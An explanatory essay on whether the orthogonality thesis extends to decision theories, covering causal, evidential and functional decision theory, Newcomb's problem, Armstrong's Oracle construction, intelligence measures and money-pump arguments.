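# Whether Any Decision Theory Can Be Combined with High Intelligence

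## The orthogonality thesis, decision theories, and the combined claim

The orthogonality thesis, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a claim in the philosophy of artificial intelligence about how intelligence relates to motivation. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom held that an agent at almost any level of intelligence could have more or less any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. He treated intelligence and final goals as two axes of a graph, with possible agents lying almost anywhere on it. In his deliberately odd examples, an artificial mind could care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, or about calculating more digits of pi, and be brilliant in pursuing that goal.

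A decision theory is a rule that picks an option, given an agent's beliefs and preferences. Philosophers have proposed several, and the leading ones differ on which option to pick when someone has predicted or copied the agent. We can ask the same question about decision theories as about goals: whether a highly intelligent agent could have any of them, or whether high intelligence rules some out, even though it does not rule out a goal as strange as caring only about sand.

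### The thesis for goals

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, which is skill at predicting, planning, and finding means to ends. Many philosophers use "rationality" more broadly. Derek Parfit, for instance, imagined a hedonist who cares about his future pains as other people do, except that he does not mind any that fall on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no stand on that, since the man might still plan superbly, which is enough for great intelligence in Bostrom's sense. Decision theorists, too, mostly argue about which theory is rational. Someone who thinks a decision theory is irrational can still ask whether a very powerful agent might use it, although it is less clear with decision theories than with goals whether intelligence already includes choosing well.

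The phrase "more or less" covers some exceptions. A very simple mind may lack the memory for a complicated goal. An agent also does not really have a goal unless the goal is connected to how it makes decisions, and that connection may take some processing power. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid can exist, but it may not stay intelligent for long. In a footnote, Bostrom further limits the claim by saying that almost any combination of goal and intelligence is logically possible, but not necessarily easy to build.

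Arbital's encyclopedia article *Orthogonality Thesis* supports the thesis with a thought experiment. If aliens promised us a million dollars for every paperclip we made, we would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. We would have to answer ordinary factual questions, such as how many paperclips a plan would yield and whether another plan would yield more. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same questions. It would do science and stay on good terms with its neighbours for as long as those things led to paperclips. The thesis claims only that at least one such agent exists among all possible designs, so it is compatible with some designs being unable to take every goal. For example, AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent whose goals concern its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, would be hard to adapt to caring about diamonds out in the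 world.

### From beliefs and goals to a choice

An agent can know a lot and have definite goals, yet still lack a way of choosing what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* begins with a student who reasons that studying for an exam is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he should not study. His mistake is to ignore that studying makes passing more likely.

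The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* assigns utilities to the four outcomes in this case: 1 for passing without fun, −8 for failing without fun, 5 for passing with fun, and −2 for failing with fun. The student is 90% confident of passing after studying and 20% confident otherwise. Studying therefore has the higher expected utility, at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, compared with 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6 for not studying.

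Such a score is an expected utility, an average of the utilities of the possible outcomes in which each outcome counts in proportion to its probability. In symbols:

EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) × U(o)

Here a is an option, the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, and U(o) is the utility of outcome o. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) present the three main theories as different readings of the word "if".

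A follower of evidential decision theory (EDT) reads it as ordinary conditional probability. She supposes she has learned that she takes option a, updates her beliefs on that piece of news, and asks how well off she then expects to be. Write E for an expectation, A for the act and X for whatever she has observed. She picks the a that maximises

E[U | A = a, X = x]

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) summarises evidential decision theory as choosing the action with the best "news value".

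Followers of causal decision theory (CDT) object that good news is the wrong thing to aim at. Yudkowsky and Soares, who side with them on this point, imagine an agent who can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill. Given that she picks the $1 bill, she probably had a reason: perhaps a strange man nearby is buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if we ask what would happen if she took the $1 bill with her surroundings just as they are, the answer is that she would be poorer. So the CDT agent replaces learning about her act with intervening on it:

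E[U | do(A = a), X = x]

The "do" operator, which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation, acts on a diagram of what causes what. One sets the act to a, recalculates the probabilities of everything that follows from it along the arrows, and leaves all other probabilities unchanged. An older formula by the philosopher David Lewis gets the same effect without a diagram. It scores an option a as Σ P(K) × U(K and a), where each K is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on her present acts. P(K) is the same for every option, so an act's score cannot rise because the act is a sign of a favourable K.

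Yudkowsky and Soares's own proposal, functional decision theory (FDT), also uses an intervention, at a different point. An FDT agent regards her choosing as a computation that may run in more than one place, for example in her own head and in the head of somebody who is modelling her. She asks what would follow if that computation had a different output:

E[U | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

FDT(P, G, x) is the output of the agent's decision procedure when P is her beliefs, G is her diagram of what depends on what, and x is her observations. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but if one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the other will too if it is working. If both happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, and the second would still have been pink if the first had been a different colour. When an FDT agent imagines choosing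 differently, she imagines changes in everything that depends on her procedure's output, wherever the procedure runs, but not in things that match it only by coincidence.

The FDT formula does not condition on the observation X = x. The decision procedure takes the observation as an input, but the agent does not use it to discard the situations she now knows she is not in. MacDermott and colleagues call this feature updatelessness. An updateless agent picks the policy that looks best from an earlier viewpoint and keeps to it after new observations. They treat updatelessness as separable from FDT's unusual notion of dependence, so an updateless version of CDT is also possible.

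FDT is also less finished than its rivals. To use it, an agent has to reason about what would be true if a mathematical function had an output it does not actually have. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody yet knows how to construct the diagram G that would settle such questions in general, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. The question of whether an intelligent agent could follow FDT is therefore a little vaguer than the same question about CDT.

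The three rules give the same answer in most everyday choices. They agree whenever everything that correlates with the agent's act does so because the act causes it. They can disagree in Newcomb-like problems, where part of the situation depends on a prediction, a copy or some other correlate of the choice.

### Newcomb's problem and the dilemma between copies

The physicist William Newcomb devised the original case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. You face two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only B. A predictor has already forecast your choice, set up box B accordingly, and left. She put the million in B if she expected you to take only B, and left it empty if she expected you to take both. In cases like yours, she has been right 99% of the time.

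| | She expected one box | She expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

We count each dollar as one unit of utility. An EDT agent takes one box. For her, doing so is good evidence that B is full, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000. Taking both boxes is evidence that B is empty, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

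A CDT agent reasons that her choice cannot change what is already in box B. Let p be her probability that B is full. Intervening on her act does not change p, so one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for any value of p, so she takes both boxes. The predictor has almost certainly foreseen this, so she usually gets $1,000.

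The FDT agent arrives at the same $990,000 and $11,000 as the EDT agent, for another reason. The predictor's forecast comes from a model of the agent's decision procedure, so when the agent imagines that procedure with a different output, she imagines a different forecast as well. She takes one box. (The labels hide some variety. Certain refinements of EDT, which build in the agent's beliefs about her own inclinations, lead her to take both.)

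Philosophers have argued about the case for more than fifty years without agreement. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has a good argument for taking both boxes. Suppose a friend saw the predictor fill the boxes and has agreed to signal which choice would leave you better off. She will signal "both" whether B is empty or full, so you already know her advice and might as well follow it. The opposing argument is that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million, people who take two nearly always leave with a thousand, and money was the only aim. Two-boxers answer that business-class passengers are also richer than economy passengers, but nobody gets rich by flying business class. On their view, the one-boxers were lucky to be offered a full box. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that luck has little to do with it, since anyone can have the million by being predictably a one-boxer.

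Causal decision theorists can also take an intermediate position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they can grant that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor makes its prediction, and still maintain that one-boxing is irrational when the time comes to choose. This position is coherent, but it leaves a CDT agent with a reason to become an agent that chooses differently.

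In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) showed that evidential and causal decision theory can conflict even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance. If r is the ratio of the small prize to the large one, the two calculations disagree once the predictor's estimated reliability, averaged over the two choices, exceeds (1 + r)/2. For prizes of a thousand and a million, that threshold is 0.5005. No one has to make a prediction in advance. It is enough that some process outside the agent's influence, such as a copy of her, tends to match her choice.

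Two copies of an agent are in separate rooms, and each can cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000; if both defect, each receives $1,000; if only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the cooperator nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as Newcomb's problem, except that the other copy's choice replaces the forecast. CDT agents defect because defecting adds $1,000 whatever the other copy does, so each copy receives $1,000. EDT and FDT agents cooperate, so each copy receives $1,000,000.

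Humans seldom meet exact copies of themselves, but they do meet people who think as they do. Lewis considered ordinary prisoner's dilemmas the most down-to-earth Newcomb problems available. MacDermott and colleagues expect artificial agents to face the pure form of these problems more often, because others can copy or inspect their source code or model weights.

### The combined claim, in several strengths

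The decision-theory version of the orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any decision theory could be combined with more or less any level of intelligence. Arbital gives a reason not to assume that this follows from the original thesis, which is about goals. Some arguments for the original thesis rest only on the vast number of possible minds, and they would equally support brilliant minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5. We doubt that such minds would stay brilliant, because bad arithmetic would cause errors throughout their reasoning, whereas a strange goal would not.

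A decision theory resembles a goal in that two agents could agree on every fact about Newcomb's problem and still choose differently. It also resembles a belief, because a poor one may leave the agent worse off by its own standards. A paperclip maximiser that ignores sand does not fail at anything it cares about, whereas a CDT agent who leaves with $1,000 would have preferred the million.

How much the resemblance to beliefs damages the combined claim depends on how strongly the claim is stated. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, distinguish weak from strong orthogonality for goals. Weak orthogonality holds that more or less any pairing of goal and intelligence is compatible in some environment. Strong orthogonality holds that the pairing is compatible in every environment. (Arbital uses "strong" differently,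 for the claim that pursuing a goal involves no difficulty beyond the difficulty of the goal itself.) Miller and colleagues mention the question of which decision theory a fully rational AI would adopt but do not pursue it. Their distinction nonetheless applies easily to decision theories.

The weak version for decision theories is that an intelligent agent with a given theory is possible in some environment. This condition is easy to meet. Where there are no predictors, copies or similar correlates, CDT, EDT and FDT agents all act alike, so an environment that suits one suits the others. Even a silly rule can succeed in the right environment. Yudkowsky and Soares invent an "alphabetical decision theory", whose followers choose whichever action comes first in the alphabet. They would do badly nearly everywhere, but very well in a world where a reliable predictor rewarded exactly those who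 chose this way.

On the strong version, such an agent is possible in any environment, including one full of clever opponents. Miller and colleagues think strong orthogonality fails for goals. An AI far more powerful than everyone around it can keep whatever goal it has, but one that needs the trust of a few powerful neighbours has reason to rewrite its goals where they can see it. For example, a paperclip maximiser might give weight to its programmers' wishes so that its promises to them become credible. In fierce competition among equals, an AI that keeps its original goal intact may not survive. Opponents could put similar pressure on a decision theory by exploiting agents who follow it. But an agent who occasionally loses $1,000 to a predictor may be no less intelligent, so an objection to the strong version has to show that the losses are large or frequent enough to keep the agent from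 being capable at all or to make it change how it decides.

Another way to strengthen the claim is to add that the agent would keep its decision theory if it were free to rewrite itself. Decision theorists call such a theory reflectively stable. Goals tend to be stable in this way, which Arbital illustrates with a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi refuses the pill because he does not want people to die and can see that taking it would lead to deaths. Decision theories are not guaranteed to be stable, because an agent might use its present theory to compare ways of choosing and find that a different one would serve its goal better. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a CDT agent who expects to face Newcomb-like problems would find this (others call the rule it would adopt Son-of-CDT). They count this against CDT, since they would expect an agent using a correct theory to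 choose to keep it. Some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept the instability but deny that it shows any irrationality. Both views are compatible with the existence of a powerful agent guided by an unstable theory, since the agent might be unable to rewrite itself or might not yet have done so.

Finally, one can claim that realistic development could produce such an agent. Possibility in principle does little to support this. Armstrong's *General purpose intelligence* begins its case for the thesis about goals by considering every possible algorithm, and expressly sets practicality aside. Bostrom makes the same reservation in his footnote. Readers easily miss this reservation. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports an informal poll in which 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have no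 relationship, or only an extremely weak one. In a differently worded poll, 10 of 13 chose options about theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny and the wording may well have influenced the answers, but the confusion is real, and readers could just as easily make the same mistake about decision theories. A decision theory might be possible, and stable in any agent that had it, even if no ordinary way of building or training an AI would produce such an agent. Development might also produce agents with a theory that they would abandon at the first opportunity.

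Those who think that high capability rules out some decision theories rely mainly on three tests. The money-pump test excludes agents who would accept each trade in a series as it is offered, even though the whole series is certain to leave them worse off than refusing every trade. The predictor test excludes agents who would lose value to someone able to forecast their choices, when they could knowingly have kept that value. The self-modification test excludes agents who would replace their own decision rule if given the chance.

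## Pairing a powerful predictor with any decision rule

One way to argue that a highly intelligent agent could follow any decision theory is to describe how to build such an agent. We could connect a system that answers questions about the world very well to a small program that chooses an act based on its answers. If the answers don't depend on the choosing program, we can replace that program with another without reducing what the system knows. Stuart Armstrong defended the thesis about goals this way, and most of his argument also applies to decision theories.

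### Armstrong's argument for goals

In *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong begins with AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent that no computer could run. AIXI weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and takes the act with the highest expected reward, whatever the reward is for. Armstrong gives it a goal through a signal that rewards it when the world comes to match that goal. He then imagines giving this agent the job of designing an AI that could exist in our world and would serve the same goal. The agent would be intelligent enough to succeed, so such an AI is possible, which is all the thesis requires.

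Armstrong then argues that anyone who denies the thesis must believe there is a goal G that no efficient algorithm in the real world could have. They must also believe that a designer with goal G and unlimited time, intelligence and resources would fail to produce such an algorithm. A human society would fail too, even with a million years and every incentive, and so would any training process or evolutionary pressure. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong. A commenter on a draft of *General purpose intelligence* replied that they are strong claims about a goal picked in advance, but that the denier only needs them to hold for some goal, which is much easier to believe. This reply works against a thesis about every goal, but does less damage to one about "more or less any" goal, which can survive a few exceptions.

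In the same discussion, a commenter suggested that Armstrong was really defending an "Upscalability thesis", the claim that if an agent with goal G is possible, then a significantly more intelligent agent with goal G is possible too.

Armstrong's most concrete construction connects an Oracle to a human-level AI with goal G. The Oracle is a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, including what a given decision would lead to. The human-level AI asks the Oracle about each of its options and takes the one that best achieves G. Together they make a superintelligent agent with goal G. Anyone who thinks a superintelligent agent could not have goal G therefore has to think either that nobody could build an Oracle or that an Oracle would stop predicting accurately when used to pursue G.

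### The same steps for decision rules

We can also give the human-level AI an ordinary goal, such as money, and vary its decision rule instead. If the AI follows EDT, it asks the Oracle what to expect given the news that it takes an option. If it follows CDT, it asks what intervening on its act would bring about. If it follows FDT, it asks what would follow if its decision procedure had a different output. In each case, it then compares the answers and takes the best option. The AI could even follow alphabetical decision theory, although it would then have no use for the Oracle's answers.

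The argument from upscalability also has a counterpart for decision theories. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) cites a 2009 survey of philosophers in which 31.4% favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and 21.3% favoured taking one. Answering a survey is not the same as living by a rule, but some of these philosophers presumably would take both boxes for causal reasons. If agents as clever as a philosophy professor can follow CDT, someone who denies that a superintelligence could do so should explain at what level of intelligence it becomes impossible.

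Someone who denies that any decision theory can be combined with high intelligence also faces the other burdens of someone who denies this about goals. Armstrong counts a whole society as an algorithm, so we can imagine a well-funded institute that consults an Oracle and always requires its director to take the causally best option. It is hard to see what would stop such an institute from existing. As with goals, we should allow a few exceptions for rules that take twenty years to apply and rules such as "choose whatever a much less intelligent agent would choose".

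In Armstrong's argument, an ideal designer with goal G builds an agent with the same goal because that agent will advance G. A designer that follows CDT has no similar reason to build another CDT agent, because it will build whichever agent it expects to serve its goal best, and that agent may follow a different decision theory. We can repair the argument by giving the designer the goal of producing a capable CDT agent, or by having someone pay it to produce one. The thesis about goals permits such a designer, so the argument that a capable CDT agent could exist still works.

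Another of Armstrong's arguments cannot be repaired this way. He thinks it unlikely that superintelligences would all converge on a few goals, partly because their designers would foresee the change and resist it. But agents who would resist a change of goal might welcome a change of decision rule. Armstrong also finds it ridiculous to suppose that all super-efficient algorithms would end up accomplishing the same task, but it is not ridiculous to suppose that they would all choose by the same rule, just as all good calculators agree about sums. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that Armstrong argues only against this sort of strong convergence, when a much weaker claim would contradict him. For decision theories, even strong convergence is a serious possibility, and the Oracle construction does not exclude it because it concerns only what could exist.

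### One model, two formulas

Everitt and colleagues make the construction exact for an agent that acts many times. At each step, the agent has a history h of its past acts and observations. It considers an act a, which will lead to some new observation e with utility u(e). There is also a hidden state s, some fact about the world that the agent cannot see and that may influence both what it observes and what it does. In Newcomb's problem, the hidden state is whether the opaque box is full. The agent has a model μ, which assigns probabilities to all of these. It values an act as follows:

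V(h, a) = Σ P(e) × [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

The sum runs over possible observations, and V(h, a, e) is the value of carrying on from there. The decision rule enters only through P(e), the probability of the next observation. An EDT agent uses μ(e given h and a), and a CDT agent uses μ(e given h and do(a)). Everitt and colleagues then expand both in terms of the hidden state:

EDT: P(e) = Σ μ(s given h and a) × μ(e given s, h and a)

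CDT: P(e) = Σ μ(s given h) × μ(e given s, h and a)

These sums run over the possible hidden states. The right-hand factor, which describes how the world responds to an act, is the same in both lines. Both agents also learn from experience in the same way, revising their beliefs about s using the whole history, including their own past acts. The formulas differ only in whether the act now being considered also counts as evidence about s.

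Suppose an EDT agent and a CDT agent face Newcomb's problem with the same model, which gives the box a 50% chance of being full and the prediction a 1% chance of being wrong. The EDT agent conditions on taking one box, which raises the probability of a full box to 0.99, and calculates expected values of $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two. The CDT agent leaves the probability at 0.5 and calculates $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for two. So the EDT agent takes one box and the CDT agent takes both.

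Everitt and colleagues also programmed the rules and applied them to five problems. They found that EDT has two versions when an agent acts repeatedly, because the agent can treat either its next act or its whole future policy as evidence. CDT has only one, because intervening on a future act provides no evidence about the present.

| Problem | EDT, next act as evidence | EDT, whole policy as evidence | CDT |
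|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | One box | Two boxes |
| With a contract on offer | Declines, one box | Declines, one box | Signs, one box |
| With a chance to look first | Does not look, one box | Does not look, one box | Indifferent to looking, two boxes |
| Parasite and kitten | Does not pet | Does not pet | Pets |
| Parasite, kitten and doctor | Sees doctor, does not pet | No doctor, does not pet | Sees doctor, pets |

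The contract costs $300,000 and commits the signer to pay $2,000 if she takes both boxes. The CDT agent buys it if she can do so before the prediction, because signing can then influence what the predictor does. In the kitten problems, a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats. Petting a kitten is pleasant and does not cause infection, but it is a sign of infection, so EDT agents don't do it. Suppose a doctor offers a test and a cure for a fee. An EDT agent who treats her whole policy as evidence notes that she would not pet a kitten if she met one, concludes that she is probably healthy, and saves the fee. An EDT agent who looks only at her next act cannot draw that conclusion, so she sees the doctor. A predictor can therefore be paired with more decision rules than the three usually named.

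Everitt and colleagues give the agent its model and assume that the model is accurate where it matters. They show that one good model can serve several rules, but not that agents with different rules would all acquire a good model.

### When the predictor has to predict its own user

The pairing is simplest when the agent is not part of what it is predicting. A chess program meets this condition because the game contains no information about the program apart from its moves. By contrast, an agent facing Newcomb's problem is part of the world that its Oracle describes. The Oracle must predict the agent's choice, which depends partly on the Oracle's answers.

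If the Oracle is so good that it is certain the agent will take one box, EDT cannot evaluate taking two boxes, because a probability conditional on an event with probability zero is undefined. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by requiring the model to give every act a nonzero probability. But the agents in their formalism follow deterministic policies, so, as they acknowledge, an agent's model of itself is always slightly wrong.

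The beliefs also have to change when the decision rule does. An Oracle given the information that it serves a CDT agent would assign a probability of about 1% to a full box, since the predictor would almost certainly have predicted two-boxing. For an EDT agent, it would assign about 99%. The construction still works, because the same method of learning should reach different conclusions about different agents. However, we can hold only that method fixed, not all the beliefs it produces.

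CDT also requires someone to decide what counts as fixed independently of the act. Everitt and colleagues show that two models can agree on the probability of every act and observation and still lead a CDT agent to behave differently, because they divide uncertainty differently between the hidden state and chance. If a modeller moves all of the uncertainty into chance, so that there is only one possible hidden state, the CDT agent starts to act like the EDT agent who looks at her next act. The EDT agent's behaviour does not change. So even a perfect forecaster of observations does not settle what a CDT agent will do. Everitt and colleagues describe the general principle for deciding what is fixed as an open question.

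FDT is even less complete, because its main open problem concerns the questions that an agent following it would ask the Oracle. Combining FDT with the Oracle is so far mostly a plan. Everitt and colleagues report a similar difficulty with two of FDT's relatives, timeless and updateless decision theory, which no one had managed to formalise explicitly when they wrote.

Many real systems have no separate predictor that could be paired with a new decision rule. *Orthogonality is expensive*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a world model suited to every possible goal is inefficient, because the agent has to learn and store a great deal that is irrelevant to its actual goal. A system trained only to earn one reward, like the early deep Q-learning programs, learns what helps with that reward and ignores the rest. This affects what developers are likely to build, but it doesn't refute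 the claim that a suitable agent could exist, since that claim requires only one possible design, even an inefficient one.

### Whether choosing well is part of intelligence

A more basic objection is that an agent with a superb predictor and a poor decision rule may not be very intelligent. Bostrom's definition of intelligence includes means-ends reasoning, and an agent that predicts perfectly but misses out on a million dollars seems weak at that. The objection is stronger under Armstrong's definition, which depends on whether an agent effectively achieves its goals, whatever goes on inside it.

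Armstrong came close to conceding the point in the discussion under the draft of *General purpose intelligence*. A commenter had suggested that the kind of thinking that improves an agent's decision theory might also lead it to better goals. Armstrong replied that all the philosophical progress seemed to be about making better decisions given a goal, and none of it about having better goals. That is a good defence of the thesis about goals, but it treats decision theory as part of intelligence.

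Whether the decision-theory version is true therefore depends heavily on how we measure intelligence. The philosophers Müller and Cannon raise a similar issue about goals. They argue that the original thesis relies on a notion of instrumental intelligence, while the claim that AI could become superintelligent and escape our control relies on a notion of general intelligence.

If intelligence is just predictive skill, the decision-theory version of the thesis is trivially true. An agent that consults a flawless Oracle and always takes the worst option would count as highly intelligent. This definition excludes only rules that would deprive the predictor of information, such as a rule against ever looking at anything new. When the thesis is this easy to satisfy, we learn little from it about how capable an agent with a given rule could be.

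A more demanding measure is success across ordinary environments, meaning those that respond only to what the agent does. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the best-known version, which *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) summarises as the ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". It is a weighted sum:

Score(agent) = Σ 2^(−K(w)) × V(agent, w)

Here w is an environment, V is the total reward the agent can expect there, and K(w) is the length of the shortest program that computes w, so simple environments get the most weight. AIXI has the highest possible score. As *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) notes, the definition places no restriction on an agent's internal workings, so a decision rule affects the score only through the rewards it brings.

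On this measure, the thesis fails for rules like alphabetical decision theory, which scores badly however good its predictor is. It holds for CDT, EDT and FDT, because they make the same choices in environments that respond only to the agent's acts. An agent could follow any of the three and have any score, including the highest.

The result changes if we include environments that respond to what the agent would do. Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) extend the Legg–Hutter measure to such environments in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* by letting the environment simulate the agent. In one of their examples, a quarter of the rooms contain a button, and the agent earns 1 point for pushing it and loses 1 point for leaving it alone. In the other rooms, the agent's action has no effect. Instead, the environment simulates what the agent would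 have done with a button, then deducts a point if it would have pushed it and awards a point if not. Always pushing averages 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 points per turn, and never pushing averages +0.5.

Four standard learning algorithms averaged between −0.24 and −0.50 after 100,000 steps. Alexander and colleagues explain that such agents seem unable to discover that their rewards depend on their hypothetical behaviour, so these results reflect the agents' lack of knowledge as much as a bad rule. But a CDT agent who understood the rules, and was sure that the button in front of her was real, would still push it every time, because pushing gains a point and causes no harm, whereas an FDT agent would never push it. Alexander and colleagues also prove that two agents can behave identically in every ordinary environment and still receive different scores on the extended measure.

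If this is what intelligence means, the thesis is false more or less by definition, at least at the top of the scale. An agent cannot have the highest score if its rule forfeits rewards that another rule would have collected, without making up for them elsewhere. People who judge a rule by its results will find this measure natural. Everitt and colleagues hold that what ultimately counts is "whether you win", and *On Functional Decision Theory* says that Yudkowsky and Soares likewise judge how rational a pattern of behaviour is by how good it is for the agent.

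However, the extended measure is a weak basis for ruling out a decision theory. A CDT agent with an excellent predictor could still outscore an FDT agent with a mediocre one. The ranking also depends on how much weight each environment gets. Alexander and colleagues obtain one of their results by giving almost all the weight to a single peculiar environment, and a similar choice could rank alphabetical decision theory first. A lower score also doesn't mean that a CDT agent is limited in what it can discover, invent or build. Bostrom allows that an agent could be superintelligent without full instrumental rationality in every domain.

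Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, turns that allowance into a specific hypothesis that even a superintelligent system could stably keep a weakness in how it makes decisions. The weakness would lead to plainly bad choices in certain adversarial situations but do little or no harm in the situations the system normally meets. Casper counts both CDT and EDT as possible weaknesses of this kind, judging them by whether an agent that maximises utility would want to commit to them in advance. This remains a hypothesis because Casper argues for it by surveying dilemmas from decision theory, which can identify conceivable weaknesses but not the ones a real superintelligence would keep. Evidence that people could rarely or never build systems of human-level ability or above with such weaknesses would refute it.

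## Money pumps and what they rule out

The money-pump test assumes that highly capable agents would not let anyone drain them through a series of trades. If so, no highly capable agent has preferences that a money pump can exploit. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives the most extensive defence of these arguments. He concludes that such preferences are irrational, which leaves open whether a powerful agent could have them anyway.

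### Pumping an agent with circular preferences

Gustafsson imagines a coffee drinker choosing among cups with one lump of sugar (A), two lumps (B) and three lumps (C). She cannot taste the difference between A and B, or between B and C, and when two cups taste the same to her, she prefers the one with less sugar. But she can taste the difference between A and C, and she prefers C because she has a sweet tooth. She therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

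Suppose she starts with A and would pay a few cents to satisfy any of these preferences. A dealer offers her C in exchange for A and one cent, and she accepts because she prefers C. He then offers her B for C and one cent, and finally A for B and one cent, and she accepts both offers. She now has the cup she started with and three cents less, and after a hundred such rounds she will have lost three dollars.

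This pump fails if she knows all three offers in advance and looks ahead. She sees that she would accept the third offer, so accepting the second would lead her back to A, three cents poorer. She prefers to stop at C, having paid one cent. She therefore accepts the first offer, refuses the second, and ends up with something she likes better than what she had.

In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020), Gustafsson and Rabinowicz designed a pump that works on agents who look ahead. The drinker has A, and the dealer tells her all his offers in advance. First, she can pay a cent to keep A and end the offers. If she declines, she can swap A for B, which also ends them. If she declines again, she can swap A for C. Working backwards, she sees that she would accept the last offer, so the second is a choice between B and C, and she would take B. The first is therefore a choice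 between paying a cent to keep A and ending up with B, and she prefers to pay. She could have kept A for free by declining all three offers. Gustafsson describes a longer version in which she pays more than a million dollars.

Earlier pumps for agents who look ahead worked only if the agent trusted herself to choose rationally later even after choosing irrationally, though an irrational choice would give her good reason to stop trusting herself. In the newer pump, the offers end as soon as she accepts one that it is rational to accept, so she only has to trust herself at points she can reach without making a mistake.

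### The four axioms of expected utility

Money pump arguments can also apply to preferences that are not cyclic. An agent behaves as if it were maximising expected utility when its preferences over prospects (probability distributions over possible outcomes) satisfy four axioms.

| Axiom | What it requires | Is there a pump? |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them | Yes, but its assumptions are in dispute |
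| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Yes, assuming completeness |
| Independence | If A is better than B, then a chance of A (and otherwise C) is better than the same chance of B (and otherwise C) | Yes, assuming completeness and transitivity for the full axiom |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B better than C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse | No, only a weaker argument that assumes the other three axioms |

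An agent can violate transitivity without having circular preferences. Imagine a second coffee drinker who cares only about taste. She is indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but she prefers three to one. Gustafsson turns her indifference into preference by adding small costs. Suppose one lump is free, two cost one cent, and three cost two cents. She now prefers one lump to two, because they taste the same to her and one is cheaper, and two to three for the same reason. If the sweeter taste is worth more than two cents to her, she still prefers three lumps to one. Her preferences now form a cycle, so the dealer can pump her as before. Gustafsson concedes that the step from indifference to preferring the cheaper cup already assumes a little transitivity, so he also gives an argument that avoids this assumption by making the cups prizes in gambles.

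Independence is the axiom that people most famously violate. Suppose someone prefers a certain $1 million to a coin toss for $3 million, because she doesn't want to risk getting nothing. But she prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, since she might get nothing either way. Many people have similar preferences in a problem called the Allais paradox.

The dealer can pump her by splitting her one-in-three chance of $3 million into a draw that she survives with probability two in three, followed by a coin toss for the money. He announces that if she survives the draw, he will offer her $1 million for certain in place of the toss. She knows she would accept, which turns her one-in-three chance of $3 million into a two-in-three chance of $1 million. She likes that less, so she will pay him a cent now not to make the offer. She is then a cent poorer than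 if she had refused both of his offers, however the draw and the toss turn out.

This pump does not assume completeness or transitivity. Gustafsson uses those assumptions only to extend the argument to people who prefer A to B but become indifferent between the two once each is mixed with the same chance of C.

### Paying a penny to avoid any risk at all

Nobody has found a money pump that guarantees a loss for agents who violate continuity. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) sets out the closest substitute. It concerns an agent who prefers A to B and B to C, but would choose B over a gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. In Gustafsson's example, someone prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but would accept no risk of death for the second bar.

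Now suppose this person has a gamble that gives him two candy bars with a 90% chance and death with a 10% chance. He can pay a penny to swap it for two candy bars for certain. He prefers two bars less a penny to one bar, and one bar to the gamble, so he pays. That seems sensible for a 10% risk of death, but the same reasoning makes him pay a penny to remove a 1% risk, or any smaller risk, however tiny. By contrast, an agent who maximised expected utility and valued avoiding death at a billion pennies would stop paying once the risk fell below one in a billion.

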